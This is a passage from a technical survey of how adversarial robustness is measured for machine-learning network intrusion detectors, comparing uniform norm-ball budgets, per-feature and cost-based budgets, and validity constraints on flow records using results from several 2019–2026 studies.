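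In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared norm balls to the fruit flies used in genetics research, because they give basic research a clear and difficult problem but do not model real-world security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found no concrete security scenario that required the standard rules. It urged researchers either to model realistic attackers or to give another reason for studying small perturbations. Measuring a model's sensitivity is such a reason, so a study of flow records can use a norm ball consistently with this advice if its conclusions are about the model.

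A detector's sensitivity to perturbation is weak evidence of how well it will catch new kinds of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) used a corrected version of the benchmark CIC-IDS2017 to compare how well detectors caught altered versions of known attacks with how well they caught attack families left out of training. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, caught 99.7% of the altered flows under the strongest attack with ε up to 0.2, but on average only 40.2% of flows from an unseen family. For a transformer designed for tabular data, the figures were 94.6% and 22.8%. Zaro recommends continuing to report robustness as a measure of how stable the decision boundary is around known attacks, but no longer citing it as evidence about unknown ones.

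### When the ball is a safe overestimate

Some researchers make the stronger claim that the norm ball gives attackers more freedom than they really have, so a detector that withstands attacks within it should also withstand real ones. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) acknowledge that attackers may not control every feature independently, but call their norm-bounded model "a realistic upper bound on adversarial capability".

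Let B be the norm ball around a malicious record and F the set of records that feasible attacks could produce from it. If F lies entirely inside B, a detector that is right everywhere in B is also right everywhere in F. Any part of F outside B remains untested.

For flow records the condition usually fails. Take ε = 0.04, one-hot protocols, and numeric columns scaled to 0–1 from ranges of 0–100 seconds, 0–100,000 bytes and 0–100,000 bytes per second:

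| Change to a malicious flow | Feasible? | Inside the ball? |
|---|---|---|
| Add one second of delay to the running example | yes | yes |
| Pause between packets so that it lasts 60 seconds instead of 2 | yes | no |
| Move data hidden in name lookups from UDP to TCP, which both carry such lookups | yes | no |
| Set the protocol to 0.96 TCP and 0.04 UDP | no | yes |
| Remove 1,000 bytes but leave the mean packet size at 500 | no | yes |

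Neither the norm ball nor the set of records an attacker could produce contains the other. A detector may fail inside the ball only on impossible records, or pass and still miss an attack that anyone could carry out by sending packets more slowly. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the general objection that norm bounds are too weak, because they impose limits that real attackers don't face, and too strong, because they assume complete control over the input.

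The argument holds for bounded changes to independent numeric columns. Suppose a detector reads only duration and total bytes, and the attacker can add at most 3 seconds of delay and 3,000 bytes of padding. Both changes are 0.03 after scaling, so the ball with ε = 0.04 covers every combination. The ball also includes shorter connections, which the attacker may be unable to produce, but including them only makes the test more conservative.

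A derived column can take a record outside the ball. With the same delay and padding, the running example's rate could be anywhere from 1,000 to 4,000 bytes per second, up to 1,500 away from its original 2,500. If the rate column runs from 0 to 100,000, that is a shift of 0.015, and the record stays inside the ball. If the column runs only to 10,000, the same change is a shift of 0.15, which puts the record outside. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) reports this effect in its experiments. Its budget applies before a correction step that restores consistency, and after that step derived columns can differ from their original values by more than ε.

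The example also needed figures for how much delay and padding an attacker can add. To show that a norm ball is a safe overestimate, the tester must estimate the attacker's abilities, which the uniform bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

Setting ε very large as a precaution causes a different problem, because a perturbation can then change the true class. Goodfellow advises choosing the largest ε that still preserves the true class, and Mangal and colleagues prove a guarantee that assumes the true label stays the same throughout the ball. If ε is large enough to allow the removal of all of a connection's bytes, the exploit can be removed too, and "benign" may then be the correct label.

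Zaro's test comes closer than most to meeting the conditions. All 82 features are numeric, and attackers may change only 42 of them, mostly the sizes and timing of their packets. Protocol, TCP flags and statistics on the server's replies stay fixed. The features are on a logarithmic scale, where ε = 0.2 lets attackers increase a typical feature by a factor of about 1.9. For the tree-based detectors, Zaro also used an exact search, which either finds a permitted change that evades detection or proves that there is none. At ε = 0.2, the search ruled out evasion for at least 99.8% of the flows tested against a random forest and practically all of those tested against XGBoost.

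Even so, between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke arithmetic rules, such as bytes per second equaling bytes divided by duration. Zaro repeated the main attacks with eight such rules enforced after every step, and the results barely changed. Under a query-based attack at ε = 0.5, the largest change was for a convolutional neural network, which caught 18.7% of attacks without the rules and 20.7% with them. This supports the view that leaving out such rules may have little effect on results. But *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022) found that constrained attacks on CIC-IDS2017 succeeded significantly less often than unconstrained ones at L2 budgets below 0.1.

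Zaro's bound is also no longer uniform, because it gives 42 columns a budget of ε and the other 40 a budget of zero. The best version of this approach therefore already depends on a judgement about what attackers control.

### A uniform bound on UNSW-NB15

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) is a good example of current practice. One of its four datasets consists of 82,332 records from UNSW-NB15. Rajhans and Khawarey convert protocol, service and connection state to integers, z-score every column, and let each column move by up to ε, which they raise from 0 to 0.30 in ten steps. None of their attacks enforces rules about what makes a record valid.

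The integers come from *LabelEncoder*, a tool in the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn that numbers categories from 0 upwards. Its documentation includes a text example in which the order is alphabetical, and says the tool is for the labels a model predicts, not its inputs.

After z-scoring, ε = 0.30 allows a code to shift by up to 0.3 standard deviations. If ICMP = 0, TCP = 1 and UDP = 2 made up 10%, 50% and 40% of records, the standard deviation would be about 0.64, so a TCP record could move from 1 to anywhere between 0.81 and 1.19. Only 1 represents a protocol in that range.

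UNSW-NB15 has many more protocols. If the standard deviation were 20 codes, the same ε would reach the six nearest codes on either side. A decision tree that splits halfway between two codes would treat a TCP record as the next protocol in the list after a shift of 0.025. With z-scored one-hot columns, the same ε would not allow any category switch.

To summarise each test, Rajhans and Khawarey use a Robustness Index (RI), the average accuracy over all budgets up to the maximum:

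RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

Here Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at budget ε. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 0.96 to 0.36, the RI would be 0.66. A detector that stayed at 0.96 up to ε = 0.20 and then dropped to 0.06 would also score 0.66 but be much safer against small changes. The index also averages over benign records, which an attacker trying to evade detection has no reason to alter.

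The results for tree-based detectors on UNSW-NB15 depend heavily on the attack:

| Detector | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |

ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one column slightly and measuring the change in loss. A tree's output stays constant until a column crosses a threshold, so most of these estimates are zero and ZOO moves in a nearly random direction. Square Attack needs no gradient because it makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. It did far more damage with 150 queries per record than ZOO with nearly 900. Over five repeats, the gap between the two scores for XGBoost averaged 0.534.

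Anyone who tested XGBoost with only ZOO would have concluded that it was robust. So even if the norm ball contained every feasible attack, a high robustness score might only mean that the search missed attacks that work. Only an exact search like Zaro's avoids this problem.

Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that UNSW-NB15's mix of categorical and continuous columns gives Square Attack more to exploit, but they don't test this. The integer codes may contribute. The shortcut Flood found in protocol and TTL may also contribute, since a detector that relies on two columns is easy to fool by changing them.

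In their tests of a neural network, PGD did less damage than FGSM, although it is normally the stronger attack. The RI was 0.733 under PGD and 0.692 under FGSM. The conference paper attributes this to how projection interacts with normalised features, and the longer study gives a similar explanation, that clipping stops PGD from reaching the edge of small balls.

There is a simpler cause. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a column by at most 0.10, while FGSM moved it by the full ε, up to 0.30. (The longer study equates ten steps of 0.01 with 0.30, which is an arithmetic slip.) Clipping is no obstacle in small balls, since four steps are enough to reach the edge at ε = 0.033. Their own test of different step sizes fits this explanation:

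| Attack on UNSW-NB15 | Furthest a column could move when ε = 0.30 | RI |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |

The FGSM score differs slightly from the earlier one because the two tests used different samples. PGD overtakes FGSM once PGD's steps are large enough to reach the edge of the norm bound. The anomaly came from the attack's settings and is not evidence that tabular data behaves differently.

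Rajhans and Khawarey are more careful about realism than in their conference paper. They note that attackers can shape byte counts and packet rates, but that some features are fixed functions of others, so their test attacks can create records that no real flow would generate. They describe their robustness values as "conservative upper bounds on realistic adversarial difficulty". Read literally, this means that real attacks are no harder than the tests suggest. The usual argument is that real attacks are at least as hard as the tests suggest, because removing constraints makes attacks easier and robustness look worse. Neither claim holds unless feasible attacks lie inside the norm ball.

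### Comparing an attack with random noise

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report such results without overclaiming. Tabular foundation models learn from many tables in advance, then classify new rows using labelled examples supplied alongside those rows. The paper tested two of them, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, alongside XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices.

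For each target, the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate its outputs, ran PGD against the imitation, and gave the altered rows to the real target. PGD could change every column by up to ε in standardised units. They say the results measure "model-space vulnerability" and don't show that each altered row could be real traffic.

They also tested random noise with the same ε. The advantage of the attack over noise is the share of correctly classified rows that the attack flipped minus the share that noise flipped:

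| Model | Largest advantage, CIC-IDS2017 | Largest advantage, N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 points (ε = 0.20) | 54.3 points (ε = 0.30) |
| TabICL | 35.1 points (ε = 0.05) | 51.4 points (ε = 0.50) |
| XGBoost | 38.5 points (ε = 0.30) | 52.0 points (ε = 0.10) |

On CIC-IDS2017, the gap between the share of TabICL's rows flipped by the attack and the share flipped by noise alone fell to 0.6 points at ε = 0.50. A high evasion rate there therefore shows general fragility rather than a well-designed attack, and the two can't be distinguished without the noise control.

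The control makes the attack look somewhat stronger by comparison, because uniform noise between −ε and ε moves each column by only ε/2 on average, while PGD can move every column by the full ε. Zaro's version is stricter because it moves every permitted column by the full ε in a random direction. At ε = 0.5, the convolutional network detected 96.7% of attacks under that noise and 18.7% under the strongest adversarial attack, so the direction of the change clearly mattered.

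### Rankings that reverse

One of the main arguments for the norm bound is that it makes results comparable, but two 2026 studies that use it reach opposite conclusions about random forests. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tests a random forest and two neural networks on ACI-IoT-2023, another dataset of device traffic. "Categorical" in the title refers to categories of attack, such as reconnaissance and denial of service. The study reports results for each category but doesn't examine how to perturb categorical columns.

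One paper converts protocol and even the flow's identifier to integers, includes port numbers and the recording time, then standardises the features and lets the attack change all 30. At ε = 0.01, FGSM examples made for one of its neural networks cut the random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to 26.8%, while that network's own accuracy was still 95.5%. Zaro also transferred FGSM examples from a neural network to a random forest, but the forest still caught practically all attacks at ε = 0.5, a budget fifty times larger.

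Raj and colleagues blame the abrupt thresholds in decision trees. Zaro's forest has such thresholds too, so they can't be the whole explanation. A likelier explanation is which columns the attack could change. If a recording lasted five days with flows spread evenly, ε = 0.01 would shift a flow's timestamp by about 21 minutes, perhaps into a period when a different attack was running. Zaro removed identifiers, ports and timestamps before training.

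Raj and colleagues defend their method as a test of the model, independent of the limits on real packets. They say an attacker could plausibly make changes of this size, but later concede that FGSM and PGD produce "broken network packet samples". They still recommend the neural network for production use and advise against the random forest. Zaro's results favour tree ensembles over small neural networks. Both studies bound the L-infinity norm on standardised columns, but an operator choosing between these detectors would also need to know which columns each attack could change.

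## The case for a different budget for each feature

Zaro's test already treated columns differently by freezing almost half of them. Other researchers go further, keeping a limited budget for the attacker but making the limit looser for some features than for others. In the running example, the attacker can add a minute of delay with almost no effort, while halving the size of the exploit might take days.

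*On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) gives each input feature its own radius when computing robustness certificates, so in two dimensions the allowed region is a rectangle instead of a square. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) replaces the radii with a matrix, which can also account for how features vary together.

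### From one radius to a matrix

Let δ be the change an attacker makes to a record. The uniform bound is ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Erdemir and colleagues use ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε instead, where Ω is a matrix with one row and one column per feature. If Ω is the identity matrix, the two bounds are the same.

A diagonal Ω multiplies each feature's change by a separate weight ωᵢ. Under the L-infinity norm, feature i can move by up to ε/ωᵢ. With ε = 0.1, a weight of 0.2 on duration allows a change of 0.5, and a weight of 5 on failed logins allows a change of 0.02. The experiments use the L2 norm, which makes the allowed set an ellipsoid.

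PGD needs only one change. If ‖Ωδ‖ exceeds ε after a gradient step, the attack multiplies δ by ε/‖Ωδ‖, which shrinks every feature's perturbation by the same factor.

The simplest choice of Ω is a mask, which lets PGD change only the features an attacker can alter. Erdemir and colleagues write the mask as an identity matrix with zeros for the frozen features. Taken literally, this would let the frozen features change without limit, because a feature with weight zero adds nothing to ‖Ωδ‖. The mask still works because their training procedure doesn't perturb those features.

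Another option is to base the weights on each feature's importance. One version makes each weight proportional to 1/|correlation|, using Pearson's correlation between the feature and the label. If bytes had a correlation of 0.8 with the label and duration 0.2, bytes could move four times as far as duration. A second version uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. Both give the largest budgets to the features the model relies on most, where a small change does the most damage. But a feature's importance to the model is a poor guide to whether an attacker can change it. Protocol is very informative in UNSW-NB15, so it could get a large budget even though changing it usually breaks the exploit.

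The third option is the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Suppose that bytes and packets, both standardised, have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.10, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 gives 0.45. The L2 distance is 0.14 in both cases. A Mahalanobis budget therefore limits changes more tightly when they go against the correlations in the data, but it doesn't enforce exact rules linking features. Erdemir and colleagues compute Σ from either all records or benign records only. The benign version allows larger changes in the directions in which benign records vary more.

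### The malware, credit and spam experiments

Erdemir and colleagues trained neural networks on adversarial examples made under each kind of budget, then tested them against attacks developed by other researchers. To make the comparison fair, they set each ε so that the average L2 size of the perturbations was about the same for every budget. The table shows the share of altered malicious inputs that each model detected.

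| Test | Average size | Ordinary training | Uniform budget | Non-uniform budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 25 | 73% | 88.4% | 95.8% (mask) |
| Windows malware | 25 | 73% | 88.4% | 89.7% (Pearson) |
| PDF malware | 1 | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% (Mahalanobis, benign) |
| Loan applications | 1 | 60% | 70.6% | 71.3% (Pearson or Shapley) |
| Twitter spam | 0.3 | 17.5% | 58.3% | 69.4% (Mahalanobis, all data) |

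The mask did best on Windows malware. Of 1,000 files built to fool an ordinary network, 832 evaded it, 233 evaded the uniform model and 25 evaded the masked one. But the researchers built the mask after observing which features the test attacks affected, and they call it the best case of expert knowledge. Without the mask, varying the budget by feature gave an advantage of at most 1.3 percentage points over a uniform budget at this size.

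The credit result is weaker still. The test used 155 altered applications, so a difference of 0.7 points is about one application. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* explains that the attack, LowProFool, lets the features least correlated with the label change most. The Pearson weights used in training let the most correlated features change most, which may be why they were rarely the best choice, a result that surprised the researchers.

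The spam results show a real gain for small budgets, but it mostly disappears at an average size of 0.7, where the uniform model caught 89.6% and the non-uniform models caught between 89.1% and 90.7%.

Some of the benefit may come from matching the sizes only on average, which lets individual perturbations exceed the uniform budget. The researchers also trained a spam model with perturbations that had to satisfy both limits. Against one uniform PGD attack, the uniform model caught 30.5%, the Mahalanobis model 61.8% and the model with both limits 47.9%. The model with both limits thus kept a little over half of the Mahalanobis model's advantage.

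None of these experiments used network flows. The credit test dropped every categorical feature without a natural order, and the spam data had only numeric features, so neither test included columns like protocol and service.

### Larger radii for one-hot columns

A separate radius for each one-hot column can allow some category changes and rule out others, which a single ε cannot do. For example, if the TCP and UDP columns have a radius of 1 and the ICMP column has a radius of 0, a TCP record can become UDP but not ICMP. But the allowed set still contains invalid encodings such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0).

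Column weights also can't set the weighted distance of each switch separately, because NSL-KDD's 70 services form 2,415 pairs but have only 70 weights. Suppose a weighted L1 budget of 1 should allow switches between two web services and between two mail services, but none between web and mail. The weighted distance of a switch is the sum of its two column weights. If each permitted switch has a distance of at most 1, the four weights add up to at most 2, so at least one switch between web and mail must also be within the budget. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* avoids this problem by using a matrix with a separate entry for each switch.

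A mask that freezes the whole group keeps the encoding valid. It suits the running example, in which the exploit needs TCP and a web server, but it would leave out an attacker who hides data in DNS lookups and switches those lookups from UDP to TCP.

*Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data* (2022) treats fractions as probabilities. Its method, M-Attack, searches over these probabilities and then samples a category. A value of (0.9, 0.1, 0) would mean a 90% chance of TCP and a 10% chance of UDP, and the sampled record would have one protocol. The paper adds a Mahalanobis distance for mixed data to keep the results close to genuine records.

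### The covariance matrix of a one-hot group

The ordinary Mahalanobis distance needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, and a full one-hot group doesn't have one. Suppose that 50% of records are TCP, 30% UDP and 20% ICMP. A column with share p has variance p(1 − p), and two columns with shares p and q have covariance −pq:

| | TCP | UDP | ICMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
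| UDP | −0.15 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| ICMP | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.16 |

Every row of this matrix adds up to zero, so multiplying it by (1, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 0), and a matrix that does this has no inverse. This happens because the encoding's three columns always add up to 1, so their sum never varies.

Numerical software often provides a pseudo-inverse for such cases. It inverts the matrix in the directions in which the data varies and assigns zero to the rest. Adding the same amount to all three columns then produces a distance of zero, so the attacker can turn (1, 0, 0) into (1.3, 0.3, 0.3), or even (11, 10, 10), without using any of the budget. Such a change should be forbidden, because genuine records never vary in this direction.

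NSL-KDD has three one-hot groups, so there are three directions in which an attacker can change the features without using any of the budget. Numeric columns can cause the same fault. If total bytes always equal bytes sent plus bytes received, an attacker can add 100 to both parts and subtract 100 from the total, and a distance computed with a pseudo-inverse won't count the change.

One remedy is to drop a column from each group. Without ICMP, TCP becomes (1, 0), UDP (0, 1) and ICMP (0, 0), and the remaining two-by-two covariance matrix has an inverse. The distances between protocols are now:

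- TCP to UDP: √(1/0.5 + 1/0.3) = 2.31
- TCP to ICMP: √(1/0.5 + 1/0.2) = 2.65
- UDP to ICMP: √(1/0.3 + 1/0.2) = 2.89

They would be the same if the tester dropped TCP or UDP instead. Adding 0.3 to both remaining columns now has a size of 1.51, because it implies an ICMP value of −0.6.

Another remedy is to keep all three columns and add a small ridge term λ to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix before inverting it. Adding 0.3 to every column then produces a distance of √(0.27/λ), which is 5.2 for λ = 0.01 and 16.4 for λ = 0.001. The distance from TCP to UDP barely changes, falling from 2.31 to 2.28 at λ = 0.01. A smaller λ increases the distance in the forbidden direction, whereas the pseudo-inverse sets it to zero.

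Both remedies fix the sum but still allow fractions. Half a switch from TCP to UDP covers half the distance of a full one, so a budget of 1.2 permits (0.5, 0.5, 0) but no complete switch. The distances also depend on how common each category is, as they do after z-scoring. Switching from TCP to a protocol with a share of 0.001 would be a distance of about 32, however easy the switch was for the attacker. Erdemir and colleagues prove that a smaller Mahalanobis distance makes an altered record more plausible, but the proof assumes normally distributed data, which a column of zeros and ones is not.

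### Which features an attacker controls

The size of a realistic budget depends on the attacker, whereas correlations and covariances come from the data. A client attacking a web server has direct control over the sizes of its own packets and the delays between them. It indirectly influences the server's replies, the total duration and the bytes per second. It has little or no influence on the smallest packet the server sends, or on how many other machines have recently contacted that server.

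elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, turn such judgements into a score from 0 to 1. It combines five values:

| What the value reflects | How it is set |
|---|---|
| Role in the connection | 0 for protocol, addresses, ports, service, state and direction; otherwise 1 |
| Number of possible values | rises from 0.5 for two values to 1 for 255 or more |
| Number n of correlated features | 0.5 + 0.5/2ⁿ |
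| Access | 1 if the attacker controls the feature or one closely tied to it; 0.5 if it depends on several such features; 0 if it depends on none |
| Dependence on the whole flow | 0.5 for means and standard deviations; otherwise 1 |

The score is the fifth root of the product, so a single zero factor makes the score zero. A duration column with three correlated features scores 0.89, and a mean packet size column with three scores 0.78. elShehaby and Matrawy class features that score 0.87 or more as highly changeable. Of UNSW-NB15's 47 features, 18 are in that class, 4 are in the middle class and 25 score zero. Of the 88 features in an improved version of another flow dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 31 are highly changeable, 19 are in the middle class and 38 score zero.

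A feature can score zero because changing it would break the attack, even if the attacker is able to change it. The score also doesn't show how far a feature can be changed. A score of 0.89 for duration could mean one extra second or ten extra minutes, so a tester who wants a radius has to estimate it separately. elShehaby and Matrawy recommend adjusting their thresholds to the network and the expected attackers.

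The main objection to any such classification is that it depends on where the attacker is. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who already controls at least one machine inside the monitored network. If malware on that machine contacts a server that the attacker also runs, the attacker chooses the sizes and timing of packets in both directions. The attacker can then set the size of the smallest reply, which was not possible in the web-server attack. An attacker can also raise a count of recent connections by opening more of them.

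An attacker's control over a feature also depends on the sensor. Apruzzese and colleagues note that some flow collectors have a fixed maximum duration. If a collector ends each record after two minutes, a ten-minute connection becomes five records, and adding delay cannot raise any record's duration above two minutes. A radius that suits one network may therefore be wrong for another that records the same columns.

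Feature budgets also cover only part of what an attacker needs. Apruzzese and colleagues list the ability to manipulate data separately from access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the model and feedback from its decisions. They consider partial knowledge of the features realistic because detectors tend to use similar features. So an attacker could reasonably guess that duration matters without knowing which durations look benign.

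### Budgets in money or effort

Attackers control some features more than others, and one way to measure this control is by how hard each feature is to change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, point out that the difficulty can also depend on the direction of the change. Removing a signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. Flow records have a similar asymmetry, because an attacker can easily add bytes by padding, but removing bytes may remove part of the exploit.

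Chen and colleagues rated the cost of increasing and decreasing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and converted the ratings into a box with separate limits for increases and decreases. They then trained decision trees to withstand any change within the box. On Twitter spam, evading their best model cost 10.6 times as much as evading a model with ordinary training. Larger boxes generally reduced accuracy and didn't always make the model more robust, so the limits needed tuning.

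A box still lets the attacker push every feature to its limit at once. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso instead limit the total cost of all the changes. In their card-fraud example, faking a different device type costs $0.10, a new email domain $0.20 and a different type of payment card about $20, a price taken from darknet markets. With one-hot encoding, each of these changes has an L-infinity distance of 1, but an attacker with $10 can afford only the first two. Across three models, about 45% of attacks succeeded with a $10 budget, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit.

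The budget can also depend on what a successful attack is worth. An attacker who wants at least $50 of profit could reasonably spend up to $1,950 to gain $2,000 from a fraudulent payment, but only up to $150 to gain $200. On loan applications, Kireev and colleagues found that training against a fixed cost budget gave little protection from profit-seeking attackers and sometimes increased their profit.

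The attack by Kireev and colleagues changes whole categories, so it never creates fractional category values. Adversarial training needs a faster method, so they use PGD with an approximate cost, which is half the L1 change within a one-hot group multiplied by the cost of the cheapest switch. A full switch has an L1 change of 2, so it is assigned the full cost of the cheapest switch. Changing a TCP record so that it is both TCP and UDP has an L1 change of only 1, so this impossible change is assigned half that cost. The approximation also underestimates the cost of more expensive switches. Kireev and colleagues chose it so that training would cover every change within the attacker's budget, but it also covers impossible ones.

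The defender has to estimate the attacker's costs. Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound is enough, since a model that resists an attacker with low costs also resists one with higher costs. They also acknowledge that their defences rely on strong assumptions about the attacker's budget and aims. For card fraud, the defender can at least start from market prices, but how much delaying a packet hurts the attacker depends on the attacker's goal. elShehaby and Matrawy give the example of a denial-of-service attack, which long delays would defeat.

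### Counting changes and mixing distances

An L0 budget, which limits how many features change, handles categories well if the tester counts protocol as one feature instead of three columns. But it treats raising a byte count from 5,000 to a billion as one change and adding a realistic pause as several. elShehaby and Matrawy note that lengthening the longest gap between a client's packets can also change the total duration, the packets per second, and the total and average gap. An L0 limit would therefore favour edits to single columns, which often make a record inconsistent. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training against L0 attacks made tree models weaker against L1 and L2 attacks.

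Gower's distance handles both numerical and categorical columns. It divides a numerical change by the column's range, counts a categorical change as 1 and no change as 0, and then averages over all features. This avoids fractions of a category, but it gives every category switch the same weight as moving a number across its entire range. Columns with extreme maximum values are still a problem, as with min-max scaling. Kireev and colleagues describe their cost model as similar to Gower's distance but more flexible, since costs can be non-linear and have no fixed maximum.

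### How the cheapest attack depends on the measure

Suppose the attacker in the running example has three ways to evade the detector:

- Rewrite the exploit so that the connection transfers 4,000 bytes instead of 5,000, still in 10 packets. This takes a day of work, valued at $400.
- Pause between packets so that the connection lasts 60 seconds instead of 2. This costs $0.10 in computer time.
- Use the server's second web port, which the monitor labels as a different service. Finding it costs $5.

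The dollar amounts are assumptions. Duration ranges from 0 to 100 seconds, bytes and bytes per second each from 0 to 100,000, and bytes per packet from 0 to 1,500. The monitor recalculates the derived columns, and Gower's distance averages over the record's seven columns.

| Attack | L-infinity | Features changed (L0) | Gower | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter exploit | **0.067** | 3 | **0.012** | $400 |
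| Pauses | 0.58 | 2 | 0.086 | **$0.10** |
| Second port | 1 | **1** | 0.143 | $5 |

The lowest figure in each column is in bold. The shorter exploit has the lowest L-infinity and Gower's distances, the second port has the lowest L0 distance, and the pauses have the lowest cost. A test with ε = 0.1 would include only the shorter exploit, which an attacker with $10 could not afford, and would miss both attacks that the attacker could afford.

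In this example, each action has a cost, whereas Kireev and colleagues assign a cost to each feature and add up the costs. Their experiments avoid features that depend on one another, so the two methods agree there. In flow data, a single pause changes both duration and bytes per second, so adding up feature costs would count the cost of that pause twice.

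## The case for allowing only valid flow records

Limiting how much each feature can change still lets an attack produce a fractional protocol number, or a mean packet size that contradicts the byte count. Many researchers therefore combine a distance limit with rules. In their tests, an altered record counts only if it is valid, close enough to the original, and different from it only in ways the attacker controls.

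### The allowed set

For an original record x, the allowed set is the intersection of three others:

A(x) = B(x) ∩ V ∩ C(x)

B(x) contains the records within the budget, for example those with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. V contains the valid records. C(x) contains the records an attacker could reach from x by changing only features they control. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) gives nearly the same definition, but counts limits on the attacker among the rules.

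A few kinds of rule cover most flow data:

| Kind of rule | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a ≤ xᵢ ≤ b | duration is between 0 and 100 seconds |
| Integer | xᵢ is a whole number | packets, bytes |
| One-hot sum | every xᵢ is 0 or 1, and Σxᵢ = 1 | exactly one protocol |
| Implication | xᵢ ≤ xⱼ | if the service is http, the protocol is TCP |
| Ratio | a·xⱼ ≤ xᵢ ≤ b·xⱼ | bytes ≤ 1,500 × packets |
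| Arithmetic | xᵢ · xⱼ = xₖ | bytes per packet × packets = bytes |
| Control | x′ᵢ = xᵢ, or x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ | protocol stays fixed, bytes can only rise |

The control rule defines C(x), and the others define V. Both columns in the implication formula hold 0 or 1, so xᵢ ≤ xⱼ fails only when http is 1 and TCP is 0. The 1,500-byte limit comes from *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019), which caps TCP and UDP packets at that size. All these rules apply to the original units, so a pipeline that scales its columns must convert the values back before checking them.

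With these rules, five changes to the running example turn out as follows:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Duration 60 seconds, bytes per second still 2,500 | breaks the arithmetic rule |
| 9.6 packets | breaks the integer rule |
| UDP with service http | breaks the implication |
| UDP with a name-lookup service | valid, but breaks the control rule |
| Duration 60 seconds, bytes per second 83.3 | passes every rule |

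The last change is still outside the allowed set if ε = 0.1, so a tester who adopts rules also needs a sensible budget for each feature. Simonetto and colleagues keep a distance limit because people check some systems' inputs by hand. That reason applies better to loan applications than to flow records.

The formula also has no term for whether the traffic still does harm. Researchers usually approximate this through C(x) by letting the attacker add traffic but not remove it, or by keeping the port and protocol fixed.

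### Searching the categories

Rounding one-hot groups after an attack often undoes the evasion, as Silva and colleagues found with 737 flows that their detector had labelled malicious. HopSkipJump made all of them look benign when it could use any values, but only 48.3% after rounding.

The alternative is to switch a record from one real category to another. An NSL-KDD record can be switched to 2 other protocols, 69 other services or 10 other flags, which gives 81 single switches. A search can score all 81, keep the best one and repeat, but it can get stuck if it discards invalid records after each switch. For example, it cannot turn http over TCP into a name lookup over UDP, because the service and protocol have to change at the same time.

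This problem is avoidable for NSL-KDD, which has only 2,310 combinations of protocol, service and flag. A tester can list them all, discard those that break a rule or that the attacker can't choose, and run the detector on the rest. A neural network can score that many rows in one batch. If the exploit needs TCP and http, only the 11 flag values remain to be checked.

The numeric columns need a separate search. Running 40 steps of PGD from each of the 2,310 combinations would take 92,400 gradient calculations per record, which is practical for a modest sample. If nothing evades the detector, the tester has covered every category, but PGD may still have missed a numeric change that would evade it.

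### Keeping the numbers consistent

The simplest way to handle numeric rules is to run an ordinary attack and discard the invalid results. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial-risk models, warns that few valid successes may then reflect an inefficient attack rather than a robust model.

Repairing invalid adversarial records afterwards can fail just as badly. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, ran PGD on 389 botnet records and then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid record near each result. The PGD results all fooled the neural network but none was valid, and once the solver had made them all valid, none fooled the network.

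The same researchers also built the rules into the search by giving each broken rule a penalty:

- For a = b, the penalty is |a − b|.
- For a ≤ b, it is max(0, a − b).
- If two rules must both hold, their penalties add up.
- If either of two rules is enough, the smaller penalty counts.

Constrained PGD (C-PGD) then looks for the record that maximises the model's loss minus the sum of the penalties.

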